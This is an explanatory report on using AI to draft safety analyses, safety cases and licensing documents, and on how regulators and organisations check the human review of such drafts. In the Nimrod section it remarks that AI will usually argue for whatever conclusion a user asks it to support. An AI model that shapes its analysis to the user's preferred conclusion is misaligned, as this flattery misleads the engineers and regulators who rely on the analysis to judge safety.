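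The models also did badly at assigning safety levels. GPT-5.5 matched the engineers in 41.5% of cases, and the best result for any model was 53.3%. Two engineers who independently reviewed the reference answers agreed about 90% of the time, but that figure covers more than safety levels, so the comparison is rough.

The most dangerous mistake is to rate a hazard as QM when it needs special safety requirements. Across the nine models, this happened to 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had rated A, B or C, and to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first. These hazards would still be listed in the table, but with a rating that means they need no special safety requirements.

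Writing out the reasoning nonetheless made several models look more accurate. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, went from matching 23.7% of safety levels to 53.3%. This is probably because QM is a very common rating in these projects, so a model that gives it more often will be right more often but will also dismiss more real dangers. A company that chose its AI tool by overall accuracy could pick one of the more dangerous ones.

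Some of the disagreements may not be AI errors, because the engineers who made the original ratings may have known things about the car or the project that the short descriptions left out, and three examples may not be enough to learn how an industry applies its scales. Results for one malfunction may also not hold for others. Still, in both this test and the radiotherapy study, AI was more useful for suggesting or describing hazards than for deciding which ones matter.

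An older study was more favorable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models could do tasks in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) "with a high degree of accuracy". STPA is a method for finding how accidents could happen when parts of a system interact badly or are not properly controlled, even if no part breaks. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, the control actions that could cause the hazards, and rules to prevent those actions. The researchers tested their software on analyses that people had built. That may partly explain the better result, since a step is easier to complete once somebody has decided what the system includes and which losses count.

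*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same method to the AI tools themselves, treating a tool and the engineer who uses it as a system that could go wrong. The hazards it identifies include a request to the model that the tool never records, two documents produced by different versions of the model, and a report emailed while the tool's own error checks are still unresolved. Someone who reads only the finished report could not see most of these problems. Ordinary software controls can prevent some of them, for instance by blocking export until someone has dealt with the errors.

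### Can AI write the safety argument?

In a safety case, engineers argue from evidence that a system is safe, which a list of hazards alone doesn't show. They might claim that a train's brakes are acceptably safe because they have identified every serious hazard and each one has a safeguard that passed its tests. A critic then looks for "defeaters", or reasons the argument could fail. For example, nobody may have tested the brakes on ice.

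In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works that proposed using language models to write assurance arguments or find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. Only eight described a test of whether this worked, and Graydon and Lehman found none of the tests convincing. Some studies asked the model about the notation engineers use to draw safety arguments, but the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and it fully matched more than half of them. But the published examples in such tests were older than the models, which may have seen them in training. They were also small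 academic examples, far simpler than a real safety case, which can run to hundreds of pages.

This review covers older models, so it provides little evidence about what current ones can do. Its criticism of the tests is more relevant today. The car benchmark uses confidential industrial cases, so the models are much less likely to have seen the answers, but it covers only hazard ratings and safety goals, not a complete safety argument.

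Graydon and Lehman also point out that AI changes the engineers' job from writing an argument to supervising one, and nobody knows how well engineers supervise. They suspect that the savings are small because AI mostly saves typing, and the hard part is thinking. They suggest that researchers compare AI with a cheaper alternative, which is giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters. For the skin cream company, the item "Do two products share equipment?" would have been enough to find the missing row.

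### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases could be empty long before AI could write them. In September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and reached a hot air duct. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

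The aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to find this kind of danger. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The aerospace company BAE Systems did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

The review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the checks failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was finished. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off without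 reading any of the BAE reports. People at all three organizations assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

The table had a row for the fatal hazard, but nobody had properly assessed it. Someone who read the file could have found it, unlike the missing cleaning step in the skin cream example. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the safety case did not address at all the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started. None of the staff at the base where the Nimrods were stationed had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

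AI could worsen several faults that he found in military safety cases generally. Consultants made documents longer to justify their invoices and wrote about equipment they might never have seen. The documents were also written to argue that a system was safe, when they should have examined what could make it unsafe. AI can write 500 pages almost as easily as 50, has no hands-on experience with aircraft, and will usually argue for whatever conclusion the user asks it to support.

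But a user can also ask AI to argue that the aircraft is dangerous, or to list every hazard in the file that is still open. The second request would probably have revealed the Nimrod's fire hazard in minutes. That might not have saved the aircraft, since the ministry's team eventually considered the hazard and misjudged it.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the armed forces or their regulator write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. An engineer following this advice could use AI to shorten a draft, but not as a substitute for mechanics who know about problems such as fuel leaks.

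### Safety work that cannot find the problem

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) named a wider problem behind cases like this. Safety work suffers from "probative blindness" ("probative" means able to prove something) when it makes people more confident that a system is safe, even though the work could not have revealed a problem. Rae and Alexander found examples in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

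Suppose 10% of designs have a serious flaw, and managers believe their safety review catches 80% of these flaws. When the review finds nothing, they will conclude the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 2.2%. But if the review could not have found the flaw, the chance is still 10%. The managers may then cancel an expensive test they would have paid for had they known this, leaving the system less safe than if there had been no review.

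Review theater usually involves someone who did little work, but probative blindness can also affect people who worked hard and honestly, such as the reviewer who compared every row of the skin cream table with the factory's records.

AI drafting could also make safety work less revealing. An engineer who writes a hazard analysis has to think through how the system works, and sometimes discovers a problem while doing so. If AI writes the analysis, the company may lose those discoveries, even if the document is equally good. It is unclear how often this happens. AI drafts can also prompt people to think, as when the radiotherapy team found three serious risks by arguing about a list of AI suggestions.

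### AI drafts for nuclear licenses

This question matters most where an accident could be catastrophic, as in nuclear power, where several organizations already use or are developing AI to draft licensing documents. A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it will adequately protect the public. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical report by the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the AI industry, lists several projects. Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data to support licensing. Atomic Canyon works with two national laboratories, and Lloyd's Register works with Microsoft to apply OpenAI models to nuclear power at sea.

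The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power but does not issue NRC licenses, completed a demonstration with the company Everstar in 2026. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that Everstar's tool, Gordian, wrote a 208-page chapter of a license application in about a day. The department estimates a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that still needs work.

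Experts had already written preliminary safety documents for the reactor, and Gordian turned them into a chapter in the NRC's format, with citations. It did not do the safety analysis itself, which makes the achievement more modest, but also less alarming, than if AI had worked out on its own how a reactor could fail.

The department acknowledged one significant weakness in the tool, which did not always distinguish a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 700 to 750°C and must never exceed 800°C. If the draft gives 800°C as the top of the normal range, it removes the safety margin. Both numbers are in the source documents, so a reviewer who only confirms that each number has a valid citation will miss the error.

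The AI Now Institute has two main objections. The first is that AI makes mistakes and people will fail to catch them, partly because of automation bias. The institute also expects that checking AI drafts properly would take longer than writing the documents by hand. The second objection is that the people responsible for a reactor write down their reasoning mainly to understand its dangers and to show the regulator that they do. One of the British nuclear regulator's principles requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards", and an operator cannot do that by submitting an analysis that its own engineers do not understand.

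The first objection relies partly on old evidence. The institute cites a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model correctly answered fewer than half of the factual questions, and a study from early 2025 in which programmers worked 19% slower with AI. Current models are much better, and Gordian works from documents it can cite.

The prediction that checking would take longer than writing also looks doubtful for this kind of draft. Suppose a team of three usually works 40 hours a week for five weeks, or 600 hours in all. Checking 208 pages at an hour each would take 208 hours. Using AI would still save time unless checking and corrections took nearly three hours per page. That could happen if reviewers had to redo calculations, but it seems less likely when experts have already done the analysis and AI has only rearranged it.

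The second objection is stronger because it would hold even if the AI made no mistakes, but its strength depends on what the AI does. Engineers who have analyzed a reactor themselves lose little understanding if software puts their results into the required format, but they could lose a great deal if it also chose the accident scenarios. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from the process. The argument about understanding supports a narrower rule, that a company's own engineers must do the analysis and be able to explain it.

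The department responds that AI will write drafts and experts will spend their time refining and reviewing them. It also says the tool found missing and inconsistent information in the source documents that people might have overlooked through several rounds of review. Experts wrote detailed instructions that require the tool to cite its sources and check its own work. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's head AI scientist, who says a set of presentation slides points to a more ambitious plan, "including the elimination of human intervention". That would go well beyond the drafting the department described to Nuclear News.

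NRC staff will have to read what these tools produce. A May 2025 executive order requires the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. If AI lets companies submit longer applications, or more of them, the staff will have less time for each page unless the agency hires more people or uses AI itself. In April 2026 the department said it was seeking a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing.

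A department spokesperson relayed one expert's verdict on the first chapter but gave no count of errors or omissions. The preliminary source documents were also incomplete, and the department says this caused the gaps in the AI's chapter. For the next phase, it plans to use approved safety analyses from companies that volunteer. Independent engineers could then compare the AI's chapters with those analyses and count the hazards and limits the AI dropped or changed.

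## What do regulators require of the person who signs?

FDA could cite Purolea for not reviewing its AI-written documents because drug regulations already made a quality unit responsible for approving them. Rules that cover more industries usually place the duty on the organization that builds or uses an AI system. They require the organization to choose, train and equip the person who signs. The signer's own duties mostly come from narrower rules, such as Rule 11 for lawyers in American federal courts.

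### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets its main human oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and some systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it misbehaves, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

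Knowing that a system can be wrong is weak protection against relying on it too much. The students in Lyell's study knew that alerts could be wrong, but they still made far more mistakes when an alert was wrong. A provider might try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with an on-screen warning, and the article does not require anyone to measure whether the warning helps people catch more errors.

The organization that uses the system must also, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time and leaves the organization free to arrange the work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to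 an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not how many files that person has to review in a day.

The organization must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs might not show what the reviewer opened or read. Six months is also short for conflicts such as insurance disputes, since van Terheyden's denial was not reversed until seven months after his blood test.

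Article 14 prescribes a method for one use, the remote identification of people, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities as disproportionate.

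None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers scheduled them for August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products. Once the duties apply, a breach could cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*.

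The July regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Under a separate requirement, people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent and trained.

Article 14 will probably not cover many of the documents discussed so far. Software that drafts court briefs for lawyers or security reports for auditors is not on the act's list of high-risk uses. The act also exempts some listed systems if they only do a narrow or preparatory task, which could include drafting.

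### When a human decision counts as human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as by refusing them a loan. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but they can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

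Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender could try to evade it by paying someone to click "approve" on every result. In guidelines finalized in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organization cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the impact assessment it prepares for risky uses of personal data, the organization should record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

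A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, would almost certainly fail this test. It is harder to judge a reviewer who spends two minutes on each file, reads the AI's summary and always agrees. Under guidance on a similar case from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

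That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the rate of agreement alone cannot show whether a reviewer is careful. If the AI is right in 99% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, and so will a careless reviewer who rejects one file in 100 at random.

Britain has since changed its version of the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision came from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases.

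The new British law also reduces what a company gains by pretending that a person decided. It generally allows fully automated decisions, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell anyone affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender that admits its software decides can therefore stay within the law, and it could spend its reviewers' time on customers who object. But many people with good grounds to object never will, as with insurance appeals.

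Both laws protect individuals from decisions about them. They barely cover a hazard analysis or a supplier's security report, even though a mistake in one of those could harm more people than a refused loan.

### The draft rules for drug factories

European regulators have proposed more specific rules for medicine manufacturing. The July 2025 draft, *Annex 22*, comes from PIC/S, an international group of agencies that inspect drug factories. The annex would become part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, the standards inspectors use to judge a factory.

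The draft states that manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. In other applications, qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for making sure the output is suitable. The draft doesn't say whether writing a procedure counts as a critical application. A wrong temperature in a cleaning procedure could ruin a batch, but only if somebody follows the procedure, so a manufacturer could argue that the effect is indirect.

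Two other provisions come closer to measuring a review than the AI Act's oversight articles do. When a company has tested a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, it must monitor that person's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records of the checks, and for critical processes that may mean reviewing every output. These requirements make sense because the person's checks replace some of the testing, so the company needs to know whether the person can do them well.

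The draft also says a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. If human inspectors find 85% of cracked vials, a model that finds 80% is not good enough. Few hospitals or law firms could provide the equivalent figure for their own reviewers.

These provisions cover only models that predict or classify and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes language models. Companies that responded to the consultation wanted more room for generative AI. The European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, as part of reconsidering the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Regulators had not adopted the annex by August (IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026)). If they allow language models, it will matter a lot whether they keep the requirement to monitor the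 person who checks the output.

### FDA and the doctor who is expected to check

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from FDA's rules for medical devices. One of the four conditions for the exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet this one, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data it uses, and what patient information it lacks. The guidance defines automation bias, covers errors of both commission and omission, and says urgency makes the bias worse. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition because the professional is unlikely to have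 time to check it. A tool that estimates a patient's general risk of a future heart problem can be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot.

The 2026 revision relaxed other parts of the policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA used to insist that exempt software offer more than one option. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That may make errors harder to catch, because a doctor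 can accept a single recommendation without having to compare it with others.

Cooley also points out that FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 conference paper on aerospace systems. The criticism is fair, but Lyell's prescribing experiment and Dratsch's mammography study offer better support for the concern, since both are more recent and involve medical decisions.

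A bigger weakness is that FDA considers how urgent the decision is but not how busy the doctor is. A patient's question about a repeat prescription is not urgent, but a doctor who has 36 seconds for it has no more time to check than she would in an emergency. In its examples of exempt software, the guidance says the user "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but the developer does not control the doctor's schedule. The guidance is also not binding, and it is addressed to software makers, not hospitals.

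One example in the guidance is close to document drafting. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional is expected to review, revise and finalize the text. Britain's MHRA reasoned similarly when it decided that AI scribes are not medical devices. Both regulators assume that a clinician will check the output, so they check the software less, and neither decision requires evidence that clinicians catch the errors.

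### What the rules leave open

| Rule and status | Who reviews | What the reviewer needs | Record | If the rule isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | People assigned by the organization using the system | Competence, training, authority, support | System logs, for at least six months | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Someone able to change the decision | Authority, competence, all relevant data | Extent of human involvement, in the impact assessment | Decision counts as automated; fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
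| UK act of 2025 (since February 2026) | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement | Nothing specific to the review | Decision counts as automated and safeguards apply; fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| Annex 22 (draft) | Trained operator | Training, consistent performance | Records of the checks | Nothing until adopted |
| FDA guidance (not binding) | Health professional | Time, and an explanation of the recommendation | None | Software may be regulated as a medical device |

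Most of these rules require a competent person with the authority to disagree. None sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors the reviewer must catch. The narrower rules are similar. American laws on coverage denials specify who must decide and what to consider, and audit rules require workpapers to show who reviewed them and when. An organization can satisfy much of this with a job description, a training certificate and a signature, and the signature is often the only evidence that anyone reviewed a particular document.

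Regulators have a reason not to set precise minimum review times. Twelve minutes would be too long for a two-line letter and far too short for a 500-page safety case, and a reviewer could meet the minimum by leaving the file open without reading it. Regulators could still say more about working conditions, as the 2012 mortgage settlement did by requiring reasonable time for signers.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, examined 37 British and EU documents on how to check AI used in public services. Both the British and EU documents call for testing and human oversight, but they leave organizations to choose most of the measures and thresholds. Yorke stresses that this is not a failure in itself, because the people doing a task often know best how to check it. But they should then have to justify their choices.

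One British framework recommends testing whether users without technical training can spot invented or biased output. Its example of a passing mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. However, a poor system can reach that mark if reviewers miss enough defects. If 30% of outputs are defective and reviewers notice a third of the defects, they will reject 10% of outputs and accept 90%, so a system that is right only 70% of the time will pass.

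A rule can also require competent reviewers without ensuring that they see the right documents. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older model, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into policy topics, using eight versions of the setup that were about equally accurate. She applied the same rule to each version, sending an answer to a human if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. Depending on the version, the rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers (about 11 to 490) for review.

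In the version that sent 0.9% of answers to human review, nearly a third of the answers that no human would have seen differed from the original human coding. This may be partly because that version reasons before it answers, so the software may have read the score too early. But an agency could easily make the same mistake and still truthfully state that trained staff review all uncertain cases.

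### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials can overrule the software, or require human involvement to be "meaningful".

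Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. Research shows that they defer to wrong advice, override correct advice, and struggle to tell one from the other. Giving them explanations or more authority does not reliably help. A ban on purely automated decisions can therefore lead to decisions that differ little from automated ones.

His second objection is that the requirement does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would otherwise struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that an official always has the last word. The vendor can then blame the agency for any mistakes, and the agency can blame the official. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

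*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the second objection. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. Those conditions helped make the score acceptable to the court, but it had no data on how often judges disregard a misleading score.

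The experiments described earlier support a weaker version of the first objection. Reviewers usually caught some errors, and physicians did better when ratings warned them which recommendations to doubt. This suggests that people can oversee AI to some extent, but that their ability varies widely with the task and conditions. The rules rely on that ability without requiring evidence of it.

### Is an imperfect duty better than none?

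Whether the requirement does harm depends on what an agency would do without it. Suppose officials decide benefit claims by hand and get 8% wrong. An AI system gets 12% wrong, but the agency expects reviewers to catch 80% of its errors, which would leave 2.4%. They catch only 20%, which leaves 9.6%. If the agency adopted the system because it trusted the review, the requirement led it to replace a better process with a worse one, as Green fears. If it would have adopted the system anyway to save money, the reviewers reduced the error rate from 12% to 9.6%.

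Green's own proposal would address the first situation. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. In the example, reviewers must catch a third of the AI's mistakes to match the old process. The agency could give staff 30 files with known errors, which would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 20% from one who catches 80%.

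The proposal has drawbacks. The evidence can go out of date when the vendor changes the model or even its instructions. Staff who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they will a year later. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a law firm with five employees. The evidence could also become another document that nobody reads, as Michael Power would predict. But testing reviewers at least produces a number that can embarrass the agency, which a policy stating that review must be meaningful does not.

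Others could defend the duty to review as a deterrent. A reviewer who may have to explain her decision under oath has a reason to open the file, and a compliance officer can cite the law when a manager wants 49 signatures an hour. Injured people could also enforce the duty. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents about nH Predict because its plans promised that physicians would decide, and a legal duty could support similar demands where a plan made no such promise.

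How well penalties deter skipped checks depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a proper check costs $20 of a reviewer's time, 10% of drafts are defective, and one in 50 defective documents leads to a penalty. Skipping a check then brings a penalty one time in 500, so the penalty must exceed $10,000 for checking to be worthwhile for the reviewer's employer. If better AI cuts the defect rate to 1%, the penalty must exceed $100,000. A duty that regulators enforce only after harm therefore deters less as drafts improve. Penalizing the skipped check itself would avoid this problem, but regulators would need to be able to detect it.

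Penalizing someone who cannot comply is also unfair, and probably ineffective as a deterrent. A nurse who has two minutes per file cannot check each one properly, however large the fine. The case for the duty is much stronger when the penalty falls on whoever sets the workload. The EU rules are well designed in this respect because their fines mainly target organizations.

### Where courts and regulators have enforced the duty

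Enforcement is most visible where a narrow rule names a responsible person and an outsider can check the work. The Purolea letter and the penalties for fake citations are examples.

Among the broader rules, the GDPR has the longest record. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's statement that its employees had reviewed the cases. The appeal court found that in several cases the human involvement was not much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on their rights under Article 22. The ruling shows that a court need not accept a company's statement that somebody reviewed a decision.

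In December 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Article 22 may still apply even if an employee at the lender signs the refusal. The same reasoning might apply to an AI-written summary that a reviewer nearly always follows, though the court did not decide that.

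In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it managed its riders by algorithm without the required safeguards, including a way for riders to obtain human intervention. Cases like this are easier to prove than cases of token review because the company has no reviewer to name.

The other rules remain largely untested. No published decision appears to have applied the new British test, and no FDA action seems to have been based on automation bias. When national authorities start to enforce Article 14 in December 2027, they will have to decide whether a system was "effectively overseen" if its reviewer had the training, the authority and a stop button but approved every file.

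## How can anyone tell whether a review took place?

If a reviewer approved every file, either all the files were sound or she was not really checking them. Her signature fits both explanations. Her software's records, such as timestamps and edits, can sometimes rule one out. A stronger method is to plant errors in her files and count how many she finds.

### What the traces can show

Review software can record much of what a reviewer does at almost no cost.

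| Trace | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who accepted responsibility | People can sign without reading |
| Timestamps | More approvals than anyone could check in the time | Someone can approve unread files at believable intervals |
| Time on page | The longest she could have spent reading | The window can stay open while she does something else |
| Share of text edited | That somebody changed the draft | Changes of style count as much as corrections |
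| Wording across files | That somebody copied findings | AI can phrase the same empty finding differently each time |
| Sources opened | Which records she could have compared with the draft | She can open a record without reading it |

These traces are much better at showing that a review was empty than that it was real. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent seconds on each claim with PxDx, which is too little time to read a patient's record. If a claim stays open for 12 minutes, the doctor may have read the record or may have been doing something else.

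Requiring a trace of review can also make it useless as evidence. If a hospital blocks the "approve" button for the first two minutes, a busy reviewer can open five files in separate windows, answer her email, and then approve all five in a row. Before the rule, her four-second approvals would have stood out in the log. Now every file appears to have had at least two minutes of attention. An inspector can still catch some of this by adding up the times. If the log shows that a reviewer had 200 files open for 12 minutes each in a seven-hour day, the total is 40 hours, so she must have had several files open at once.

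Repeated wording is suspicious mainly when it concerns facts that should differ, like the test results in Delve's leaked reports.

The most useful evidence is probably a log of the source records the reviewer opened. If she never opened the medication list, she did not check the doses against it. Once she knows about the log, she can click through every record without reading it, but the correct dose will at least have appeared on her screen.

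### How airports test screeners with fake weapons

Weapons are so rare in luggage that an airport cannot judge its screeners by how many real ones they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for people who monitor radar or inspect factory products. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce threat image projection at checkpoints.

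The best evidence on whether threat image projection works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. When screeners suspected a threat, they pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether it was fake. If it was, they had to examine the bag again without the fake threat, in case it also held a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag.

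Screeners who found more fake items also found more real ones. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on fake items with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fake ones, so a screener's score probably overstates how many real items she would find.

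One likely reason is that some of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images in which the system had put the item among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

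Reviewers can also learn to recognize the fakes. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had gotten better at finding weapons or had learned to recognize the images.

### Planting errors in documents

A hospital could test its reviewers in the same way. It could plant 60 seeded errors (known mistakes that somebody puts into a document on purpose and removes before anyone uses it) in discharge summaries. If the reviewers catch 45, their detection rate is 75%. With only 60 errors, luck matters, so the hospital should also calculate a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fits the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives the limits as

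(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 0.75, *n* is 60 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 63% to 84%.

The hospital can use this to estimate the risk in its signed documents. If 10% of drafts are defective and reviewers sign 98% of the sound ones, about 2.8% of signed summaries are defective, with a range from 1.8% to 4.0%. This estimate is much more useful than "a physician reviewed every summary". The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

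Sixty errors are enough to tell a working review from an empty one, but not to rank the reviewers. The hospital would need about 250 errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who catches 75% from someone who catches 85%. A reviewer who reads 35 summaries a day, 2% of them with a planted error, would take about a year and a half to see that many. A team of ten would get through 60 errors in nine working days. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends pooling data before drawing conclusions. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 fake items per screener for a rough comparison, and an average of 214 for the reliability that experts recommend when a score has consequences for the screener.

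The hospital also has to count false alarms. A reviewer who sends back every summary would catch all 60 errors but never approve an accurate summary. The airport data lacked this count because the system did not separately record when screeners mistook a harmless item for a weapon.

Removing the planted errors is the most dangerous part, because a wrong dose that reaches a patient's chart could cause the harm that the review should prevent. The safest design keeps the clean summary as the only official version and shows the reviewer a temporary copy containing the error. Once she has approved or rejected the copy, the software shows her the planted error, deletes the copy and gives her the clean version to review. It should also stop her from printing, sending or copying text from the temporary version. Swapping the files by hand would be reckless, because people can pick the wrong one. The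 lawyer in *JMOR Properties* said he had filed the wrong draft. Summaries that somebody needs within minutes should not contain planted errors.

Reading 2% of summaries twice adds about 2% to the reviewers' workload, plus the time to write convincing errors. Planted errors may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss errors when they are rare, because reviewers come across mistakes more often.

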